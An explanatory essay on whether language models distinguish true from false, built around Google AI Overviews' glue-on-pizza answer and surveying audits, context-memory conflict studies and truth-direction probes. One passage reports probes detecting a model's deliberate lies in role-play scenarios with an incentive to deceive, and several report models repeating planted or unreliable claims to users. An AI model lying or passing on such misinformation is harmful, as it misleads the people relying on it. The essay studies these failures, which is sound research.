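Xu and colleagues compared overviews with the pages they cite. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States, across 19 subject categories, and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into single claims, checked 98,020 of them against the text of the cited pages, and found 11.0% unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all the claims checked, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview said that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, while the page it cited said that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Human annotators agreed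 with the model on 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Weather overviews did badly because they seem to have used live figures from Google's own data feeds, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers' software read them. The software also skipped social media sites, including Reddit. If those sites supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

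A supported claim can also be false. Fucksmith's comment fully supports the advice to add glue to the sauce, so an audit of this kind would count that advice as a success if the audit's software could read Reddit. The 11.0% figure measures how faithfully the system reports its sources, so the copying program described above would get a perfect score.

The results also depend heavily on the method. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their health category. *Does the Citation Matter?* examined 24,060 statements from medical overviews and could score only about half of them against a cited source. It estimated that 56.7% of those had support, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%. This estimate already corrects for its automated judge, HallOumi, being stricter than human coders.

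At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi, which makes HallOumi, measured the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 factual questions with known answers. According to the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, each round covered 4,326 searches. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when the hardest questions went to Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. Oumi's own report, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), bases its detailed Gemini 3 results on a smaller set, the 1,609 queries for which Oumi could assess both the overview and its sources.

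In that group, 91% of overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. Webb also compared the two versions on the same 158 queries. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The newspaper presented the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, which slightly understates the problem, because they are shares of all overviews. Among correct answers, the share rose from about 42% to 60%.

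Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors, that one AI system was grading another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. The last objection has some force. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the question writers had to choose questions that made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so the error rate on ordinary searches could be lower. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a version that Google corrected, and that Oumi checked a small sample of its automated judgments by hand.

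According to the Miami Herald's reprint, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own tests, and the company says that overviews do better because they draw on search results. Some of their accuracy therefore comes from the web pages, as it would with the copying program. But the system does not simply copy. When reporters asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. The error arose in the summary, not in the source as in the glue case.

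### Whether a silly question deserves a true answer

In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) gives a different reason for not using such answers as evidence, arguing that they are correct in one sense. Someone who asks Google how many rocks to eat already knows the answer. She wants something funny to show other people, and a serious warning would disappoint her. Sarkar says the rock answer lacks "superficial" correctness but has "discursive" correctness, because it gives people what they need for a conversation about AI. He suggests that once an answer becomes famous, probably nobody who repeats the search needs the advice.

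He then argues that researchers should stop presenting these answers as examples of incorrect behaviour, because the answers take space from genuine risks and harms and make serious examples look frivolous by association. Researchers also have better ways to find failures, such as red-teaming, in which testers systematically try to make a system misbehave.

Sarkar explains persuasively why the answers spread, which strengthens the point about selection, but his account is less convincing as a reason to ignore them. An insincere question can still be a good test. Psychologists who study vision, for example, show people optical illusions even though they do not need to be told how long the lines are. The user's purpose also does not explain how the system produced the answer, since nothing suggests that it recognised a joke and played along. Sarkar himself attributes the rock and glue answers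 to the system's difficulty in recognising satire or applying common sense, and accepts that such an answer may mislead someone without the background to see that it is absurd.

His argument fits the question about eating rocks better than the one about pizza. Hardly anyone sincerely wonders how many rocks to eat, but cheese does slide off pizza, and a person who typed "cheese not sticking to pizza" could well have wanted help fixing that.

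### Whether some errors are too absurd

Critics can reply that the glue advice differs from an ordinary mistake such as a wrong date, because no one who could tell true from false would recommend eating glue.

The signal detection example shows how much of this reply is right. Suppose that absurd falsehoods score −2 on average, well below ordinary ones, and the threshold is still 1. The good discriminator then accepts 0.13% of them, or about one in 740, compared with 16% of ordinary falsehoods. A system with no discrimination at all accepts 84% of statements, whether true or false. It therefore accepts an ordinary falsehood about 5 times as often as the good discriminator does, and an absurd one more than 600 times as often. So critics are right that an absurd error is much stronger evidence than a wrong date, as long as it comes from a fair sample. But even a good discriminator will accept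 some absurd falsehoods if it handles millions of queries, because it will encounter many of them.

This supports Toby Walsh's appeal to the best explanation more than it supports premise 2. Absurd errors make it more likely that language models have no notion of truth. How much more likely depends on how often the errors occur, which the screenshots of May 2024 do not show.

People find glue an absurd pizza ingredient because they have handled glue and eaten pizza. A system could have a working distinction between true and false and still misjudge the claim that glue belongs on pizza because it knew too little about glue. A critic might answer that a model trained on much of the internet must have had warnings against eating glue in its training data. That is plausible, but the complaint is then that the model failed to use available knowledge, rather than that it lacks a notion of truth.

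### Error patterns that would support the argument

Critics would have a much better case if they could point to a pattern in the errors. For the most direct evidence, researchers could give a model many pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true, such as "Glue is safe to eat" and "Mozzarella is safe to eat", and record how strongly it endorses each. If the AUROC stayed close to 0.5, the level expected by chance, across many subjects, the model's answers would show no sign of a distinction between true and false. A high AUROC would not prove that the model has the notion, because most true statements are also common, and the model might be endorsing them for that reason.

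Errors that follow popularity would be a second useful pattern. If language models know only what is popular, as Walsh claims, they should do well wherever the popular answer is true and fail wherever it is false. The glue answer fits this prediction badly, because many pizza recipes leave out glue and the advice to add it came from one obscure comment. The chatbot seems instead to have relied too heavily on a page that matched the query. A later section covers experiments inside language models that try to separate truth from popularity directly.

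Other cases suggest the same thing. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post saying he had beaten other technology journalists in a hot-dog-eating championship, which he had made up. A day later, according to the Miami Herald's reprint, Google named him first among journalists known for eating hot dogs. One page was enough, but probably nothing else on the web contradicted it, and a trusting human reader might have believed it too. Research reported by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, found that overviews sometimes reinforce conspiratorial ideas suggested by the search terms, so those errors seem to depend on how the question is worded.

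Failure to respond to correction would also be evidence that the notion is missing. The Bangladeshi editors withdrew their story when they learned where it came from. Google's overview was still recommending glue in June 2024, with a link to a news article about the original mistake. This is perhaps the strongest evidence against the system in the whole episode, because the source it cited contained the correction. But it is a single case, and it too became known because people were looking for failures.

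A model that gives up a false answer when a user objects may only be agreeing with the user. To test this properly, researchers would also need to challenge its true answers, with equal confidence and evidence that looks just as good, and compare how often it changes its answer in each case. If it abandoned true answers as often as false ones, critics could reasonably say that truth made no difference to what it would assert.

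## Why a model repeats a source it could have rejected

A language model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly processed plenty of text implying that glue is not food. The overview still recommended glue after the search component supplied a page recommending it. Researchers call a disagreement between a model's input and what the model learned in training a *context-memory conflict*. If such a conflict produced the glue answer, the model may have had the information it needed to reject the advice, and its failure to do so would not show that it lacked a notion of true and false.

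### From joke to advice

Fucksmith's comment addressed the exact complaint in the query, "cheese not sticking to pizza", and imitated real cooking advice, even giving a quantity. A system that matches pages to queries by words and topic cannot distinguish a deadpan joke from a sincere tip. A Google spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that some overviews are wrong because joke posts or satirical sites match the query most closely.

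The model then had to write a summary. Google's stated aim is to show only what top web results support. This does not tell us how the model's instructions were worded, but it favours repeating a page over objecting to it. Taken literally, it rules out a warning from the model's own training unless a retrieved page contains the same warning, and few pages about pizza mention that glue is inedible. Augenstein (2025) also writes, in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, that models give priority to text that closely resembles the query. The comment's resemblance to the query may therefore have made the search more likely to retrieve it and the model more likely to repeat it.

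Relying on retrieved pages is usually a good policy. In the tests in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), access to search raised models' accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. The Columbia Journalism Review described the opposite error, in which a model denies something true. Hours after the US military captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a version of ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Its training data ended in September 2024.

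### Reporting advice and giving it

A summariser can truthfully write "A Reddit user recommends putting glue in the sauce" without endorsing this bad advice. Journalists did this when they covered the story.

The overview presented the glue suggestion as its own advice. The wording that 404 Media quoted, which begins "you can also add", attributes the idea to nobody, and "also" places it on a list with sensible suggestions. Readers take a sentence addressed to "you" as a recommendation, even though the whole overview could be defended as a report because it sits above search results and links to its sources. Google itself called the result "less-than-helpful advice". The answer about rocks was closer to a report because it attributed the recommendation to geologists, although real geologists had recommended nothing of the kind. Roytburg quoted another overview that stated without attribution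 that "Eating the right rocks can be good for you".

The glue answer returned in June 2024, in a clearer case of the same confusion. According to 9to5Google, a developer named Colin McMillen had searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". The overview he received drew on news articles that mentioned the quantity to ridicule it, but the overview presented it as an answer.

Android Authority could not reproduce that overview but did get a featured snippet, which highlighted "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news article. Google produces these snippets without generative AI. A system can therefore pull a quotation from a story that debunks it without using a language model to write anything, so the June episode is weaker evidence about language models than it first appears. The query was also worded as if some amount of glue was right.

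### How often a wrong document displaces a right answer

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) cited the glue and rock answers as examples of the problem they wanted to measure. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news, dates, names and places, and asked six models each question without a document. They then supplied a document that contained the answer, but in most versions they had altered the answer. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the original to ten times as much, and altered names from slightly wrong to comical.

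The table gives results for four of the models. The first two columns of figures cover cases where the model had answered correctly by itself and the document was wrong. The last column covers cases where the model had answered incorrectly by itself and the document was right.

| Model | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Kept its own right answer | Adopted the document's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
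| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

These models date from the time of the glue answer, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results show that a model can have the right answer available and give a wrong one because a document contains it. Relying on the document also had a benefit, since GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly from memory and 94% with an unaltered document.

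The further a document's altered value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for one use, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. It also accepted a document in which Wu and colleagues had changed a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, but not one that changed it to "Simpsonsopolis".

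The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its original answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model gave to the words of that answer. In the subject where confidence had the largest effect, each 10-point increase reduced the chance of following the document by 4.5 points. GPT-4 also followed documents less often when the prompt invited it to use "reasonable judgment" than when the prompt told it to "strictly adhere" to the text.

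Wu and colleagues then tried a simple correction. They had the model answer with and without the document and kept the answer it was more confident in, after adjusting for its usually higher confidence with the document. On cases where exactly one of the two sources was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Switching between the answers at random, at a rate that wrongly rejected the document as often as the correction did, gave only 57.5%. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about which answer was right that its normal answers did not use.

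Other findings complicate the comparison with glue. In matched tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 58% of cases when given one document, and in 38% when given four related documents as well. Additional pages probably helped less with the pizza query, because pages that omit glue do not contradict a page that recommends it. Augenstein reports that conflicts between a document and what the model has learned are rare in pages retrieved from the real web, and that artificial tests exaggerate their effects. Her group also found, unexpectedly, that a misleading text overrides facts that never change more easily than facts that do, so it is not safe to assume that a model will hold on to a fact as settled as the inedibility of glue.

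### How the task changes the result

A model should stay close to a page when summarising it, but not when checking facts. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether models adjust in this way in *Task Matters*. They first found questions that a model answered consistently, however the questions were phrased. They then wrote passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might be that the planet's gravity made them, and the absurd one that a dance party did.

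When GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in *ClashEval*, had to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage, it was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its own knowledge interfered, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. The instruction did not fully control which source the model used in either task. When the task was only to copy out a sentence, however, the conflict made little difference to any of the models.

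If an overview's task is mostly to extract and rephrase, absurdity may therefore do little to keep a suggestion out. In an example from Sun and colleagues that closely resembles the pizza case, a passage about toothache advised readers to polish off the decay with sandpaper and put motor oil on the tooth. A model that was supposed to answer from the passage repeated both suggestions. The researchers had told GPT-4o to grade the answer by the supplied material, but it marked the answer wrong because the methods were dangerous. Although this was a mistake under the test's rules, GPT-4o rejected advice that a model with a different task had passed on.

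### How the wording changes the result

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied whether the way someone expresses a false belief affects a model's response. They expressed a false alternative to each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London." After each statement, they asked the model whether the false answer was right and, separately, whether the true one was. They counted a model as following the statement only if it said yes to the first question and no to the second. For each of the 16 models, they analyzed only the facts it got right when no false statement came first.

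Commands, formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and the tone people use with children were all unusually persuasive. Weak claims ("might be"), questions and reports of someone else's belief were unusually unpersuasive. The last result suggests that the models are at least partly sensitive to the difference between reporting a claim and asserting it. Fucksmith's comment was a confident recommendation, which is probably more persuasive than "someone online thinks glue would work".

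In two of the three families, larger models accepted fewer false statements. Post-trained models also mostly accepted fewer than models without post-training. But all the models were fairly small, and the statements were single sentences rather than web pages.

### Tests with unreliable sources

The programmer Simon Willison responded to the glue and rock answers in a blog post, *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, writing that "Gullibility is a fundamental trait of all LLMs". Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) also began from those answers in *The SMeL Test* and measured something close to this trait. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters and generated documents about them in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, The New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed rants. Each document had a web address showing its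 supposed source. In the prompts, they warned the models to discard untrustworthy sources.

The models did worst when an untrustworthy document was the only one with an answer. They should have replied that they did not know, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 repeated the document's claim more than 99% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 37% of cases when the document came from 4chan and 71% when it was fan fiction. This situation resembles the data void that Google blamed for the rock answer.

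The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When Britannica contradicted Reddit, Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong answer or none 41% of the time, GPT-4o 28%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8% and o3 1.5%. The last two are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The results support Willison's view that the weakness is widespread, but its severity depends heavily on the model and on whether a better source is available.

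The remaining task, writing a factual summary from two sources, is the most like an overview. Between 57% and 87% of summaries included a claim found only in the Reddit document, depending on the model and the other source. Reasoning helped less. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's intermediate steps described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but its summary included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. All the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them separately.

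Because the agencies and disasters were fictional, no model could have known that a claim was false. The test therefore measures how models judge sources, whereas *ClashEval* measures what a model does when it already has a competing answer. The glue answer involved both, since the model could have discounted the comment as an apparent forum joke or rejected the advice because glue isn't food.

A model can also treat satire as fact when it hasn't seen the source. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked models questions based on The Onion, similar satirical sites and ironic Reddit posts, without giving them the source text. One question asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. In the sample wrong answer, a model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the French and Italian governments. Instructions to be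 brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting such misinformation, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain what is wrong with the question, which could also be a problem for Overviews because they are short.

Suzan Verberne, who studies language processing at Leiden University, told MIT Technology Review that developers could instruct a model to assess a retrieved document's quality before answering. "Proper instruction helps a lot!" she said. The prompts in *ClashEval* support her claim, but Ahdritz and Kleiman gave such an instruction throughout, and it was far from enough.

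### A comparison that would isolate the cause

To find out why a model recommended glue, researchers could give it three tasks in separate conversations. It would answer the pizza question without a web page in its input, answer the same question with Fucksmith's comment in its input, and judge whether the comment's advice was sound.

| Without the page | With the page | Judging the advice | Likely explanation |
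|---|---|---|---|
| No glue | No glue | Unsound | The model can reject the advice and does |
| No glue | Glue | Unsound | The model can reject the advice, but its answer follows the page |
| No glue | Glue | Sound | The page changes the model's assessment, or the model knows too little about glue |
| Glue | Glue | Sound | The model has learned something false, and the page is not to blame |

The first task also needs a direct question, such as whether glue is safe in pizza sauce, since a model could leave out glue simply because recipes don't include it. The third also needs some sound advice, such as mixing some cheese into the sauce, because otherwise a model that rejected every suggestion would pass.

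No published study reports this comparison for the system that Google ran in May 2024. Google changed it within days, and Ahdritz and Kleiman noted that overviews were still disabled for the offending queries in July 2025. *ClashEval* covers the first two tasks, but for other models and other facts, and finds many cases in which a page displaced a correct answer. The toothache example covers the last two, though possibly with two different models. In an informal test described in The Verge Today's *Mm delicious glue*, the writer asked the search assistant Perplexity how much glue to put on pizza, and it replied that it would "strongly advise against" any, though it may have retrieved different pages from Google's. Together these results make the table's second row the most likely explanation of the glue answer, but they do not establish it.

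The same comparison would distinguish the glue answer from another famous error, the one about "strawberry" in the title of Sarkar's paper. When users asked how many times the letter r occurs in the word, chatbots in 2024 often answered two instead of three. No page had misled them, so neither removing a page nor judging sources better would fix the error. The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens rather than letters. Software might split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" and pass the model a number for each piece, which doesn't show the spelling. To count the letters, the model must have learned how each piece is spelled and must keep an accurate tally. It often does better if the user types the letters with spaces between them. Splitting words differently would not have prevented the glue answer, which repeated a source.

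### Whether a notion that gives way to a page is idle

A critic might accept that the model had enough information to reject the glue, but still see little point in saying it has a notion of true and false if that notion stops working whenever a document disagrees. People value the ability to tell true from false largely because it protects them from being misled by what they read and hear.

Models don't accept every claim they are given. In these experiments, they were less likely to accept a claim if it was absurd or tentative, or if they were confident of their own answer. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) found similar limits on 107 contested issues, such as school uniforms and gun control. Authoritative arguments in the input often changed the positions of nine leading models, but every model that took the full test kept its position on some issues even when it was given arguments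 for only the other side. Because these are mostly matters of opinion, the study shows that models don't follow every document, but not that they resist false ones.

The rest of the objection stands. These systems judge sources badly, and whatever distinction they have between true and false may not affect their answers. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires that a belief-like state affect what a model writes. A model that calls fan fiction unreliable and then copies from it fails to use its own assessment. The models fall somewhere between the two jurors in the earlier example, the one whom a smooth witness deceives and the one who believes every witness.

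A critic can also object that models might reject absurd claims only because the text is improbable. "Simpsonsopolis" is a false answer, but it is also a very unlikely string of letters, so a system that tracked only the probability of text would reject it too. *ClashEval* cannot rule this out, because changes that moved a document further from the truth generally also made its text less likely.

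## Evidence that models separate true from false statements internally

A model's answers alone don't show whether it rejects "Simpsonsopolis" because the claim is false or because the text is improbable. Researchers can investigate this more directly in open models, whose weights are public, by reading the numbers the model computes as it processes a statement. If those numbers differ systematically between true and false statements, step 3 of the argument from failure is wrong about at least one sense of "a notion of true and false", namely truth-tracking, even if some of the model's answers are absurd.

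### How a probe works

Software splits a sentence into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, computes 4,096 of them for each token at each layer. Later tokens don't affect the lists of earlier ones, so a model can represent whether a whole statement is true only at or after its end. Researchers therefore usually record the activations at the last word or the full stop.

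A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers write simple statements and label each one true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true).
2. They feed the statements to the model one at a time and record its activations at a chosen layer and token.
3. They fit a probe that predicts the label from the activations alone. The model's own weights do not change.
4. They test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different topic.

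Testing the probe on a different topic matters because a probe that uses thousands of activations can easily find a pattern that separates true from false statements only when they are about cities.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones. They often find w by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. They prefer simple probes because, as *Not One Belief* (2026) notes, a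 probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode.

An even simpler method is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Suppose a model had only two activations. Two true statements produce (3, 6) and (5, 4), which average to (4, 5), and two false ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 1). The difference of means is θ = (2, 4). The first true statement scores 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30 and the second scores 26, while the false ones score 10 and 6. The point halfway between the two averages, (3, 3), scores 18, so a sensible choice is b = −18. A new statement that produces (4, 3) scores 20, so the probe gives it a probability of σ(20 − 18) = σ(2), or about 0.88, of being true.

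### Early probes and the word "not"

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They fed these to two of Meta's models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the next statement, it was right only 54% of the time, so its activations contained information that its answers did not reflect.

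To check whether their probe was memorising, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels. The probe then fit only 62.5% of its training examples, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. It was less accurate on 245 statements that OPT had generated, reaching 71% only after they tuned the threshold on some of those statements.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain how it works. Researchers pair each statement with its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and train a probe to minimise the sum of two penalties:

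- consistency: (1 − p(statement) − p(negation))²
- confidence: the smaller of the two probabilities, squared

The first penalty makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the sentences is true. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.5 to both sentences has a total penalty of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.01. Burns and colleagues reported that the probe's accuracy was often above 80% and, on average, slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. For GPT-J, the only model in their study with the same basic design as today's chatbots, the probe's accuracy was 62.1%.

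Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who later proposed the four standards for belief, then repeated both methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. A probe of Azaria and Mitchell's type labelled 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into such statements, accuracy fell to 37% to 41%. Adding negated statements about companies to the probe's training data raised it only to 53% to 60%.

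Accuracy well below 50% means that the probe was detecting something that tends to accompany truth in sentences without "not" and falsehood in sentences with it. One candidate is how closely the two things a sentence mentions are associated. "The earth" and "the sun" are just as closely associated in the false sentence "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as in the true sentence "The earth orbits the sun".

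The method without labels did no better, with an accuracy between 50% and 57% despite low penalties. At the last layer, the probe met both requirements by detecting the word "not", giving an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one.

### Transfer, model size and interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to settle the matter with cleaner data. They tested Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of numbers. They also included negated statements and statements joined by "and" or "or".

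Marks and Tegmark first had to find where in the network to look for information about a statement's truth. They gave a model several statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to mark. They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those it had computed for the same sentence about Toronto. Some replacements over the statement's last word and full stop pushed the model towards TRUE, so Marks and Tegmark looked there.

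In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean as true or false. The two sets of statements have little in common except that each contains both true and false ones, so this is strong evidence that the models represent the same distinction between true and false in both.

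The distinction between true and false also became more abstract in larger models. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction. A similar progression occurred across the layers of the 13B model for statements about cities and their negations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that factual truth becomes separate from features such as negation only in the middle layers.

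Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing these activations changes what a model does. They had the model mark Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE while they added the truth direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally marked true ones, or the reverse. For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE is normally +0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, a gap of 1.6. If adding the truth direction raises the figure for false statements to +0.56, the increase is 1.36, and the effect is 1.36 divided by 1.6, or 0.85.

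A difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones in the 13B model, and 0.81 and 0.95 in the 70B model. Logistic regression directions from the same data classified the translations about as well, but their effects in the 13B model were only 0.33 and 0.52. So a direction can classify statements well even if the model doesn't mainly rely on it.

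### Why negation misled the early probes

It remained unclear whether models have one truth direction or a separate one for negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions account for most of the pattern. They approximate the activations a for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the statement's topic and sentence type, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, depends on the wording. True affirmative statements lie further along it than false ones, but "not" reverses the order.

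A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two directions, which was θ = (2, 4) in the earlier example. Suppose that true negated statements average (4, 1) and false ones (2, 5). Their average scores are then 12 and 24. Since the probe's threshold is 18, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. However, the first activation is higher for true statements in both the affirmative and negated groups. The difference of means for the negated statements is (2, −4), and averaging this with (2, 4) gives (2, 0), a direction that separates true from false statements in both groups.

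In Llama 3 8B, a classifier based on the general direction was right about 94% of statements on topics missing from its training data. Logistic regression did equally well once its training data included negated statements. Bürger and colleagues also tested 26 role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, with and without an incentive to lie. Their classifier separated the model's clear lies from its clear truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. For the lies it identified, the activations indicated that the statement was false even though the model had just written it.

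They found the same two-dimensional structure in Llama 2 13B and in Google's open model Gemma 7B. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the general direction to the larger, newer Qwen3-32B and reported an AUROC of 1.0, a perfect score, for both affirmative and negated statements.

### A study of fourteen small models in 2026

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared 14 open models from six families, all with about three billion weights or fewer. It used pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one statement's activations from the other's removes most of what the two share, and the study took the main direction of the remaining differences as its truth direction.

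Two checks support the results. The study recorded activations at the full stop that ended every sentence, so the probe could not simply detect the word that differed. The study also randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and repeated the whole analysis 200 times, including the choice of the best layer. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 45 pairs of familiar facts, the highest AUROC was 0.938 with the real labels and averaged 0.588 with the random ones.

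The main comparison used 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection that includes obscure facts such as the mother tongues of minor historical figures. Vicidomini also estimated how many such facts each model knew by asking it to complete 200 prompts. These estimates are probably too low, since a model may know a fact but complete the prompt differently. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Facts it completed correctly | AUROC, single direction | AUROC, full linear probe |
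|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 |

Across all 14 models, the full probe's AUROC ranged from 0.644 to 0.903, so every model separated true from false to some extent, though some did so poorly. The study reports that within each family, a single direction comes closer to the full probe's score in models with more knowledge. Its figures only partly support this, because the two Gemma and two Granite models show the opposite. Gaps in knowledge probably still explain some of the low scores, since Qwen2.5-1.5B's full probe reached 0.989 on the familiar facts but 0.854 on CounterFact.

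The study also reproduced the problem with negation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, meaning that it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

### Wording, probability and popularity

True statements also tend to be more probable as text than false ones, more often repeated, and more widely believed. If probes detect one of these properties rather than truth, Toby Walsh's remark that such tools know only what is popular could be true of a model's internal representations as well as its answers.

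Researchers first have to rule out that probes rely on clues in the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the letters and words of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. Accuracy was near chance for most groups of statements, but 97% to 99% for the number comparisons, because the words alone determine which number is larger. A probe that succeeds only on those comparisons therefore shows very little. But a wording classifier trained on the number comparisons classified only 49% of the Spanish translations correctly, while the probes reached 97%. Garg concludes that the text cannot explain this transfer from numbers to translations.

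Negated statements help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although this makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of a statement and the probability the model gave it had a correlation of 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. The correlations were 0.95 and −0.89 for statements about what Spanish words mean. A probe that read only probability would therefore do well on affirmative statements and badly on negated ones.

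Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to detect probable text, using nonfactual text that ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. This probe separated true from false statements well for the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some other groups, especially those where true statements are improbable. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability.

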